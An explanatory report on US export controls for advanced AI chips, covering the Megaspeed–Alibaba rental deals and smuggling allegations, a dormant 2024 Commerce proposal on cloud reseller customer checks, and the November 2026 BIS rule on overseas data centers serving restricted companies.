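In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia still defended Megaspeed to the New York Times that autumn, saying it had found no evidence of smuggling. The two positions are compatible, because a supplier can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, but only the defense was public at the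 time.

### Alibaba's payments

Megaspeed bought far more hardware than it could afford on its own. Its purchases came to more than a thousand times its cash balance in 2023, and it had no revenue that year. In 2024 its assets rose from $33 million to $3 billion.

A large part of the money came from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed on January 8, 2024. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement was for Megaspeed to rent computing power to Alibaba. On June 18, Apex prepaid up to $474 million in fees. As security, it received shares in Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and a claim on Speedmatrix's computer and network equipment. Customs recorded 60 servers with H200 chips in Indonesia on June 12 and 30 with H800 chips in Malaysia on June 21. Bloomberg describes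 these as the beginning of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports.

The same person called the prepayment a deposit and said it was normal for "neoclouds", specialist GPU clouds that usually wait for a committed customer before they buy chips. That is plausible, because buying chips or lending money for them is a large risk without a customer. But it also means Megaspeed may have bought many of its chips with one Chinese customer already in mind.

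Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carry the findings. The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is neither Megaspeed's revenue nor the value of its chips. These are some of the largest entries:

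| Other party | Recorded transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Apex | Refundable deposit for 615 computing modules, March 2025 | $2.12 billion |
| Apex | Refundable deposit for 440 Blackwell systems, March 2025 | $1.52 billion |
| Aivres | Order for 249 GB300 modules, July 2025 | $804 million |
| Aivres | Order for 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million |
| Aivres | Order for 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million |
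| Aivres | Order for 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million |
| Aivres | Order for 818 H200 servers | About $199 million |
| YTL DC South | 96 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia for seven years | $897 million |

Aivres is a California server builder with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023. On paper, the chips passed from Nvidia to Aivres to Speedmatrix. Megaspeed then sold access to the chips to Apex, which belongs to Alibaba. The records also include about $300 million in cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries.

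Two comparisons suggest that the customer's orders and the hardware orders were closely linked. Apex's two deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. The GB300 modules from Aivres cost about $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the additional components that Megaspeed ordered for them. If the deposits were for similar machines, they covered roughly the full price of the hardware. Reuters also lists, among the Alibaba entries, a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules, the same number as the H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres. The simplest explanation is that Megaspeed ordered those servers to fill that agreement, though the match may be a coincidence.

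Such links are common in the rental business, but they matter legally because BIS reads "for an entity" to include indirect purchases. Apex is a restricted company because its parent, Alibaba Group Holding, has its headquarters in China. The parent's legal seat is in the Cayman Islands, but the test depends on the location of its headquarters. A deposit equal to the price of the machines looks something like an indirect purchase, especially when the depositor also holds a claim on the equipment. But Megaspeed owned the servers, and Apex could get its deposit back.

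The 50 percent test is harder to apply because nobody has published Alibaba's share of each data center. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed rented much of its computing power to Alibaba. The internal records do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely. Reuters could not establish which transactions Megaspeed completed or whether anyone had obtained the necessary US licenses.

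### The smuggling allegation and Megaspeed's denial

US authorities have also been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. This allegation is much more serious than renting to Alibaba, because shipping such chips to China without a license was illegal throughout the period. According to the New York Times, US officials who visited a Speedmatrix data center in Malaysia found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected that the chips might be sent on to China but had no firm evidence. The chips could also have been in boxes because the building was not ready. Singapore's police opened a separate investigation into possible breaches of Singapore law.

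Bloomberg has since found restricted hardware at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at the site, offered a GB300 rack as security for a loan, and the loan documents included the rack's serial number. Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed and that their relationship is ordinary business. In 2024, Megaspeed used a picture of the Shanghai project when it described its largest data center to investors.

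A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment by air from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs form described the goods as "storage chassis" but used the product code for computing servers. Each unit was priced at $264,108, far too much for a chassis and close to the price of an H100 or H200 server in Megaspeed's records, about $244,000. This is good evidence that someone shipped servers to Shanghai under a false description, but not that Megaspeed did. Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and it could not establish how the GB300 rack reached China.

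Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing. In Mint's *What is Megaspeed?*, the company says that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illegal transfers or other violations. It has hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance. A count would be useful because it could show that the chips are in Malaysia rather than Shanghai, but outsiders would need the serial numbers and Megaspeed's purchase records to check the result.

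The investigation became front-page news in the autumn of 2026, when reports alleged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang and that she had links to the Chinese government. Reuters could not verify those links, and China denies them. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. BIS's rule took effect on November 19, while he was out of the post.

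Before the rule came out, three people told Reuters, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve chips abroad because they expected the scandal to bring tighter restrictions. The companies mainly feared the Remote Access Security Act. Given this sequence, the scandal probably hastened the rule, although Congress had been working on the same gap since 2024. The Megaspeed investigation also began long before the scandal, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

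On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not claim in the rule that a diversion had occurred. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error, says Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and plans to challenge the decision. The listing adds little to the public evidence of smuggling because the department published no specific findings.

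### Lawful rental, concealed rental and smuggling

Any rules broken by renting chips differ from those broken by smuggling them, although news coverage often treats the two as one story. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China. They allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and that a substantial portion went to China. No court has convicted the defendants. If the charges are true, the crime was moving the servers to China, and a customer who had rented the same servers outside China would have been in a very different legal position.

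The table sorts the cases by what the parties reportedly did. Megaspeed appears twice because its rentals to Alibaba and the suspected shipments to China are separate matters.

| | Lawful rental | Concealed rental | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Outside China | Outside China | In China |
| What the Chinese company gets | Computing power | Computing power | The chips, or computing power from chips in China |
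| What the parties hide | Nothing essential | The user's identity or its Chinese parent | The destination, the buyer or the goods themselves |
| US law before November 2026 | Usually lawful, but BIS now says that some of the chip shipments needed a license | The same, and hiding the user did not by itself make the rental an export | Illegal without a license |
| Reported cases | Tencent and Oracle; Moonshot's talks in Europe; Alibaba's rental from Megaspeed, unless Megaspeed bought the chips on Alibaba's behalf | Brisbane; the Shanghai startup in California; the Malaysian firm with local directors | The Super Micro charges; the GB300 rack in Shanghai; the suspicions against Megaspeed, which it denies |

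No one can classify Moonshot's Thai servers without knowing who owned them. If Moonshot acquired them through a supplier that had no license, the supplier broke the law even though the chips never entered China.

A rental can also turn into smuggling if the owner moves the machines to China. Tom's Hardware puts the price of an eight-chip H200 server in China at more than $900,000 in the autumn of 2026, nearly four times the price in Megaspeed's records. An owner abroad whose customer leaves therefore has a strong incentive to sell its servers into China. Renting is still more practical for a large Chinese developer, because it gets a working cluster with power, cooling and technicians and doesn't have to collect thousands of chips through the black market.

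### How much do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The reported figures mix orders, payments, imports and leases, and some count the same chips. Reuters reports that Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for capacity in Southeast Asia. Some of that money presumably paid for Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware, so adding the two amounts would count it twice.

Megaspeed's records imply a price of about $30,500 per chip for the H100 and H200 servers, at eight chips per server. If the GB300 modules are standard racks of 72 chips, they cost about $45,000 per chip. At these prices, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of purchases would amount to about 150,000 of the older chips or 100,000 of the newer ones. Tencent's lease from Oracle would add another 100,000, bringing the total for the two arrangements to between 200,000 and 250,000 chips. However, Megaspeed did not necessarily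 rent all of its chips to Chinese companies, and Oracle may not yet have delivered all of Tencent's.

For comparison, Tom's Hardware expects China to have a supply of up to 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million. Many of the Chinese-designed chips are weaker than the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so rented chips probably make up a larger share of China's computing power than of its total number of chips.

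Chinese technology groups are also the biggest clients of Southeast Asian data centers. When Nvidia told its cloud partners to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough such clients outside the United States. This suggests Chinese customers were using around half or more of the capacity at some providers. The figure of 200,000 to 250,000 chips excludes ByteDance, MiniMax and whatever Alibaba rents from companies other than Megaspeed, so the total could be considerably higher.

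## What would US cloud providers have had to check about foreign resellers?

In several of these rentals, the owner of the chips did not know who was using them. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring US cloud providers to find out who was using their chips, even when a customer came through a foreign reseller. It is the most detailed US plan so far for checking customers through an intermediary, but Commerce seems never to have put it into force.

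The plan began as a measure against hackers, who rent servers from US clouds, launch attacks from them and move to other servers before investigators can obtain the records. Foreign resellers make this easier because they may not keep track of who their customers are. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to make providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers too, and to require reports when foreigners trained certain large AI models.

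Both orders rely mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency. IEEPA did not require Commerce to claim that renting out a chip counts as exporting it, so the 2009 opinion on cloud computing was no obstacle.

### Who counted as a provider, a reseller and an owner

Commerce defined IaaS products to include free trials and "bare-metal" servers. A US provider was any "US person" offering such a product, which meant companies formed under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Commerce explicitly excluded the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order.

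It is unclear whether a second reseller that bought from the first would also have counted as a foreign reseller. The explanatory text describes a foreign reseller as having an account with a US provider, but the proposed regulation itself mentions only an account.

A beneficial owner was an individual who either had "substantial control" over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Commerce did not define "substantial control" and asked the public how to define it. A Chinese company with thousands of small shareholders has no 25 percent owner, so a reseller would have had to work out which of its executives or directors controlled it. The headquarters test in the chip rules is different because it depends on the customer's parent company rather than on an individual.

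### What the reseller had to ask

A US provider could have started or continued business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a written customer identification program, a term borrowed from banking. Each firm could fit its program to its size and risks, but Commerce set a minimum. In addition to ordinary contact and payment details, the reseller had to obtain from a foreign corporate customer:

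- the country or state under whose laws it was formed
- the names of its beneficial owners
- the locations from which it would use the service
- the date and time of each login, with the IP address.

The reseller then had to verify the customer and its foreign beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents or other means, but it had to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Its program had to set out when it would refuse an account, what limits it would place on a customer it was still checking, and when it would close an account it could not verify. Customers had to report new beneficial owners, and the reseller had to recheck its customer information from time to time.

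The verification rules would not have applied to accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons, but a provider would have needed some information from every customer to establish which accounts were exempt. It would also have had to keep its records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

### What passed up to the provider and to Commerce

Most of this information would have stayed with the reseller. The US provider would have had to keep a copy of the reseller's written program and certify it annually to Commerce. The certification would have included the number of customers, the verification methods and details of any foreign accounts still unverified, but not customers' names. Commerce mainly wanted the names on file so that investigators could request them later. If the reseller was abroad, investigators might have needed a foreign government's help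 to get the names.

The proposal set these deadlines for the main steps:

| Event | Required step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A provider takes on a new foreign reseller | It notifies Commerce of the reseller's program | Before supplying the service |
| A year passes | The provider certifies its own program and those of its resellers | Within a year of the last certification |
| Commerce asks for a reseller's written program | The provider hands it over | 10 days |
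| A provider knows that a reseller has not fixed a problem | It ends the relationship | 30 days |
| A reseller knows that a foreign customer is training a covered AI model | It reports to the provider | 15 days |
| The provider receives that report | It files the report with Commerce | 30 days from the transaction |

The last two deadlines can conflict. A reseller that discovered a training run two months after the contract began would have had 15 days to report it, but the provider's deadline would already have passed.

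If a provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program or was not making a good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it had to take steps to close the account and report any suspected hacking to the authorities. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, objected that US providers cannot see into a reseller's systems or judge its good faith. The objection is fair for day-to-day conduct, but a provider can read a written program, ask for samples of completed checks and require access to both in the contract.

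A reseller may resist such requests because the US provider could use its client list to approach the clients directly. The proposal largely avoided this conflict by leaving the names with the reseller, but the provider then could not easily notice a false name.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the US provider alone would have had to enforce the identification rules against foreign resellers, because Commerce could not do so directly. A provider that continued to deal with a reseller that had no identification program would have committed a violation. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Willful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

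### Reports on AI training

Only the reports on AI training would routinely have given the US government customers' names. A provider would have had to file one when it knew that a foreign person might use its service to train a large AI model capable of helping hackers. "Knowledge" had the same meaning as in export control law, so a provider could not have avoided reporting by refusing to look. Resellers would have had to report to the provider in the same circumstances.

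Each report had to identify the customer, its ultimate beneficial owner and the place the training request came from. It also had to estimate the number of calculations in the training run, give the expected start and end dates, and describe how the customer would protect the finished model's weights. Finally, it had to list any incidents from the previous four years in which someone had gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

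If a reseller failed to report, the provider had to ask it for an explanation and evidence that it had fixed the problem. If it still did not comply, the provider had to suspend service until it gave adequate assurances.

Commerce left the technical definition of a covered model to later rules. BSA suggested using the figure in Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, to give providers a number to apply. Even with that number, providers would not have known what a customer was doing, as BSA acknowledged, because they can't reliably tell training from other heavy computing. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic that providers could make this distinction using basic technical data.

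CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which 11 trade associations signed, further objected that providers don't normally know about a customer's training methods or security practices. It also warned that reporting might break the Stored Communications Act, a US law that bars providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. BSA shared this concern and thought that customers should report instead. That would avoid the conflict with the act, but it would mean relying on customers, who have the most reason to hide information.

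### Cutting off a person or a country

Commerce could also have imposed "special measures" to prohibit US providers from opening or maintaining certain accounts, or to set conditions on those accounts. It could have targeted a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for hacking or supplying them to hackers, or a whole country where a significant number of people did so. Both measures could have applied to reseller accounts.

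The Secretary of Commerce first had to consult the departments of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, and the Director of National Intelligence. If a measure concerned a country, the Secretary had to consider whether that country had a treaty with the United States on legal assistance and how well US investigators had been able to get information there. The Secretary also had to weigh the harm to US providers' competitiveness and to legitimate businesses. A measure could last up to a year, and the Secretary could then extend it.

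Providers would have had at least 180 days to carry out a measure. That delay makes little sense against hackers who can replace their servers in a day, but it would matter less against a reseller with a large business to lose.

A special measure would have been a powerful threat against a country with many careless resellers, but it could have been imposed only in response to hacking. A Chinese company training an ordinary chatbot in a rented data center would not have triggered one, and nothing else in the proposal barred a provider from serving such a company after verifying its identity.

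### The Malaysian cluster under the proposal

The 2024 proposal would not have applied in the invented case of the four firms. The Owner is a Singapore company with servers in Malaysia, so it is not a US provider, even though its chips are American. The proposal's coverage depended on the provider's nationality and the location of the service, whereas the export rules apply to the chips wherever they go.

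| Who owns and rents out the servers | Where they are | Would the proposal have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| A Singapore company | Malaysia | No |
| A US company | Malaysia | Yes |
| A US company's Singapore subsidiary | Malaysia | Probably not |
| A US company | Texas | Yes |

The third answer is uncertain because the US parent might own the servers and let the subsidiary sell access to them. The subsidiary could then count as a foreign reseller of its parent's service. If the subsidiary owns the servers itself, neither part of the definition seems to apply, which would have given US cloud companies a simple way to avoid the rule.

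If the Owner were instead a US company, it would have had to notify Commerce of the Reseller's identification program before letting the Reseller in the Philippines sublet the thousand H100s. The Reseller would have asked the Subsidiary for its details and recorded a real company with a real Singapore address. If the Subsidiary answered honestly, the names of its beneficial owners and the locations from which it would use the servers could have pointed to China. But the Reseller would not have had to ask where the Subsidiary's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

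The Reseller would then have opened the account, and the Owner's annual certification would have counted the Subsidiary without naming it. A report on AI training would have revealed the name, but only for a large enough model. At full theoretical speed with eight-bit numbers, a thousand H100s perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 90 days, that comes to:

1.98 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

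This is about 15 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold that BSA suggested. Under that threshold, the Parent could have trained its model on a cluster well above the size that now requires a license under the November 2026 rule, and no one would have had to report it.

The proposal would not have covered most of Megaspeed's business because Megaspeed, like the Owner in the original case, is a Singapore company with servers outside the United States. It would have been more useful for the California cluster that a Shanghai startup rented through a platform. If the provider was a US person, it would have had to record the startup's owners and source of payment. The November 2026 rule does not apply to rentals inside the United States, so the two measures cover largely different parts of the market.

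### What the cloud industry objected to

Commerce estimated the yearly cost to US companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The low figure assumes that 20 providers each check 100 new accounts a year, at $39 per check. That total of 2,000 accounts is implausibly low for the whole US cloud industry. The high figure includes all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. Commerce could not count the foreign resellers, because providers keep that information confidential, and it left out the resellers' own costs. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the reseller provisions would have cost.

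BSA expected the work to be much harder than Commerce assumed, because providers would have to examine documents in many languages and search for the owners of every customer, even a well-known public company. CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include large US cloud providers, warned that the expense would end free security services that small businesses and charities use. Commerce had already tried to limit the burden after the 2021 comments by dropping the idea of collecting national identity numbers and letting US resellers adopt their supplier's program instead of writing their own.

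CCIA also objected that collecting so much personal data could conflict with the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to collect no more than they need. Foreign governments might also demand the files that resellers kept, including those on dissidents and journalists. BSA wanted providers to keep records for at most 90 days instead of two years. Commerce answered similar comments in 2021 by saying that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption allowed its collection. It did not explain which exemption would cover a reseller in a country such as Germany.

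The associations also expected customers to leave for foreign cloud providers that asked fewer questions. BSA thought that even waiting for verification would put customers off, and asked Commerce to let them use their accounts in the meantime. Losing customers to foreign providers is a serious problem for a rule that covers only US providers. A company that needs thousands of scarce chips is probably less likely to leave than one that wants a cheap server today, but some foreign providers do have such chips, as Megaspeed's business shows. In reply to the 2021 comments, Commerce said only that it had tried to minimize the cost to US business.

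CCIA doubted that the checks would stop hackers, who could use stolen identities or disguise their IP addresses. It cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which warned that the rules might expand the market for false identities. This argument is weaker for large AI rentals, because a stolen credit card may pay for a small server but is unlikely to cover a thousand H100s for three months. A restricted company is more likely to use a real subsidiary with valid papers, whose ownership is difficult to trace.

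The industry preferred an alternative already in the proposal, under which Commerce could exempt a provider, or one of its resellers, that ran a good program for detecting and stopping abuse. The exemption did not cover the AI reports, and Commerce could revoke it at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) supported the idea but called for minimum standards, time to set up a program and a fair procedure before any revocation. Watching for abuse is a sensible way to catch hackers, because an attack looks different from ordinary use, but it would do much less to identify a restricted company, whose training run may look like anyone else's.

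CCIA also questioned Commerce's authority, because IEEPA does not cover purely domestic transactions and providers would have had to collect data on Americans to find out which customers were foreign. Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the act, and CCIA argued that this exception covers services for transmitting web content. The second argument is stronger for web hosting than for renting chips to train a model.

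### Its status since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the AI training reports and contained the express instruction to regulate foreign resellers' checks. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect. In a March 2026 Federal Register notice, he extended the national emergency on which that order relies for another year and marked only Biden's order as revoked.

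AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalized, but the database collected the text in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then, so it is probably dormant.

Commerce could still use the 2021 order to require US providers to identify their direct foreign customers. It might also be able to restore some of the reseller checks, because that order mentions sub-lessees and reseller accounts. It would need a new order or another legal basis to require the AI training reports.

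## What must chip sellers and overseas data centers check since November 2026?

Unlike the 2024 proposal, the November 2026 rule covers foreign cloud companies such as Megaspeed. A supplier now has to find out who will rent the chips before it ships them to a data center abroad. The data center needs its own license before it rents a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. Both requirements come from a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. The rule also adds a license requirement for five countries, whatever the chips are for.

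### When a shipment needs a license

Under § 744.24, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer hardware within a foreign country if:

- the hardware is an advanced AI chip or a server that contains one (related software and technology also count)
- it is going to a data center outside the United States
- the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power to or for restricted companies, directly or through an intermediary
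- the supplier knows this at the time of the transaction.

BIS identifies the hardware by classification codes. Morrison Foerster's list includes 3A090 for chips, 4A090 for computers, and several codes ending in ".z" for products that BIS classifies mainly by another function, such as encryption, but that also meet the AI chip criteria. The section does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, when a company ships it separately.

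A manufacturer can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product. The EAR's de minimis exemption normally covers a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up a small enough share of its value. According to Holland & Knight, companies that reexport or transfer such a product can't use this exemption if they have reason to know, at any point in the chain, that someone will put it to the restricted use.

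The data center operator's nationality makes no difference. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centers run by US companies, so Oracle's reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in Southeast Asia appears to fall under it.

The customers to check include companies from other countries as well as China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Country Group D:5, including Cambodia, Iraq and Venezuela. TechCrunch counted 22, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A data center should therefore check its customers against the current list in the EAR rather than a secondhand summary.

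BIS will decide applications under § 744.24 case by case. It reviews applications for direct sales to restricted companies under a presumption of denial, except for some lower-performance chips going to China or Macau, according to Katten. So, on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting the most advanced chips than of buying them.

### How many chips reach the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit falls between 757 and 758 chips:

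757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

With eight chips per server, 94 servers are below the limit and 95 are above it. TechCrunch estimates the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA.

The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to reach the limit. Four standard racks of Nvidia's GB300 contain 288 chips, which together exceed 12 million TPP if each has more than about 2.6 times the TPP of an H100. That is very likely for a chip of that generation. Unless BIS raises the limit, it will become stricter in practice as data centers replace their hardware.

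The new limit measures something different from the AI Diffusion Rule's, which would have allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low and points out that the older figure is more than twice as large. The older allowance counted shipments from all suppliers together, even if they went through different middlemen, according to BIS. A buyer that used it fully for three years would have accumulated 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H100s. The new limit doesn't renew each year, but it counts only the capacity available to restricted companies, so a data center with a million chips and no restricted customers is below it.

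The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance also excluded end users and end uses that other parts of the EAR already prohibited, so a restricted company could not have used it to buy 1,700 H100s. The comparison is therefore most useful for a foreign cloud company that intended to rent to Chinese customers. Such a company could have received 1,700 H100s a year under the older allowance, if BIS did not regard the shipment as being for those customers. It can now rent only 757 to them without a license.

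Access is easy to measure if a customer reserves particular servers. But on an ordinary cloud service, a customer may use 300 chips on Monday and 900 on Tuesday. The limit applies to the computing power a customer has access to, so the sensible measure is probably the most it can use at one time. An operator could then stay below the limit by capping the customer's account, if it knew which accounts belonged to restricted companies.

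### Adding up customers and sites

Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center. Each rental provides about 7.9 million TPP, for a total of about 15.8 million. Whether the data center needs a license depends on whether BIS adds the two rentals together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't clearly settle this.

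The wording supports either a separate limit on computing power for each customer group or a single limit across all customers. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. The law firm Katten advises data centers to track each customer group's computing power, which suggests separate limits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, expects companies to need a way to measure computing power across all their customers.

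BIS says it wants to keep restricted companies from training and running advanced models. Separate limits for each customer fit that aim better, because two competitors that each rent 500 chips can't combine them to train one model. But separate limits would also make it easy to split a large rental among companies that only appear unrelated. Until BIS clarifies which method applies, it is safer for a data center to add up the chips rented by all its restricted customers. It could lose some lawful business that way, but using separate limits could lead it to break the rule.

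BIS was clearer about dividing a rental among several sites. The limit applies to one data center or to "linked data centers", which are separate sites connected by a network so that they operate as a unified whole. If a restricted company rents 700 H100s at each of three sites, the figures are:

One site: 700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400

Three sites: 3 × 11,082,400 = 33,247,200

None of the sites exceeds the limit on its own, but if they are linked, the company has access to almost three times the limit.

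How closely the sites have to be connected is less certain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads *and* replicating data, while Katten's summary uses *or*. If an operator's three sites only store backup copies of each other's data, they would be linked under Katten's wording but probably not under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

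A restricted company can still rent from unconnected data centers. Ten of them could each provide 757 H100s without a license, for a total of 7,570 chips and almost 120 million TPP. This gap helps companies run finished models, because they can send each user's request to any of the ten sites. It helps less with training a large model, which needed chips in one place as of 2024.

### What the seller must learn about the data center's customers

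Under the rule, the data center checks its customers, and the chip seller checks how the data center does so. A note to § 744.24, quoted by Holland & Knight, requires the seller to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's checks. That information must show whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control the data center's customers.

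The required question about owners is broader than the license test. The note sets no minimum shareholding, unlike the 2024 proposal, which counted individual owners with at least 25 percent. Suppose a French company that rents 1,000 H100s has a Chinese investor with a 10 percent stake. A careful data center would report the investor, but a minority stake alone does not make the French company a restricted company. The seller then has to consider whether the investor really controls the French company before shipping the chips.

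A Singapore company wholly owned by a person living in Shanghai is a harder case. The company is headquartered in Singapore and has no parent company, so it may not be restricted under the plain wording of the headquarters test. Holland & Knight thinks the note expands the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day goes further and describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in China own or control. A seller can avoid the dispute by treating such a customer as restricted.

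BIS did not define "sufficient information". The 2024 proposal listed what to collect, down to IP addresses and login times, but § 744.24 leaves the seller to decide what evidence to request. The seller could ask for the data center's written screening policy, the ownership records of its largest customers, or a signed statement that it has no restricted customers. The signed statement is the easiest to get, but it is weak evidence if the data center has never traced who owns its customers.

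If the data center can't or won't answer, that is a red flag. Unless the seller resolves it before shipping, BIS presumes the seller knew the chips were going to a prohibited use. The license requirement depends on what the seller knows, so without this presumption the seller would be safest learning as little as possible. The presumption also gives the data center a commercial reason to cooperate, since a cautious seller won't ship to it otherwise.

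A data center may answer a seller's questions honestly and still not reveal a customer behind a reseller. In the invented Malaysian case, suppose the Owner orders more servers in December 2026 to rent out on the same terms, and the US server builder asks about the Owner's customers. The Owner's only customer is the Reseller, a Philippine company without Chinese owners, so the Owner could truthfully answer that no restricted company owns or controls its customer. But the Subsidiary would be using the servers through the Reseller, and § 744.24 covers indirect access.

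Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer therefore expects suppliers and operators to ask about their customers' customers, but warns that existing rental contracts may not entitle them to that information. The Owner may need to change its contract with the Reseller before it can answer the server builder properly. If the Reseller refuses to name its customer, the Owner can't pass the name on, and the server builder is left with an unresolved red flag about a company it has never dealt with. Katten says opaque reseller and broker arrangements can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country.

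Katten recommends that contracts prohibit resale to restricted companies and give the data center rights to audit customers, suspend service and end the contract. It also advises lenders to check a data center's customers before financing it. Section 744.24 doesn't require lenders to do this, but a borrower that loses its largest customer for lack of a license may be unable to repay.

### The notice that goes with the chips

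A supplier that doesn't need a license to ship covered hardware must still give the buyer a written notice. According to Jones Day, the supplier must explain in the notice that the buyer will need a license if it later uses the hardware to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, and that whoever uses or transfers the hardware for this purpose must apply for the license. National Law Review adds that the supplier must tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

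Every company that exports, reexports or transfers the hardware has this duty, so a distributor that resells servers must inform its own buyer. But only companies that receive hardware must be notified. In the Malaysian case, the server builder would notify the Owner, but nobody would have to notify the Reseller, because it rents the servers without taking delivery of them. The Reseller is the company most likely to know the final user, yet it may never receive an official explanation of the rule. The Owner can easily fix this by attaching the notice to its rental contract.

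### Customers that build models for restricted companies

A restricted company could benefit from a data center without using it by paying a Singapore software firm to rent the chips, train a model and deliver it. In the preamble, BIS interprets the phrase "for an entity" to include a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to one. BIS calls AI models "SI models" because an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

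The Singapore firm is a clear case if its contract is with a Chinese company and the training uses 1,000 H100s. "Providing" models covers much more. A French AI company might rent 5,000 H100s in Norway and sell access to its model to thousands of businesses, including the Singapore office of a Chinese bank. On a literal reading, the French company provides a model to a restricted company, and the Norwegian data center might need a license because of one small subscriber.

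BIS probably didn't intend to go that far. One narrower reading would count only the computing power used to serve the bank, which might amount to a few chips. Another would treat "providing" as handing over the model's weights rather than letting customers use the model online. The preamble, as the law firms describe it, doesn't settle which reading is correct. A data center can reasonably ask its large customers whether they develop models under contract for others, but it can't expect an AI company to hand over every subscriber's ownership records.

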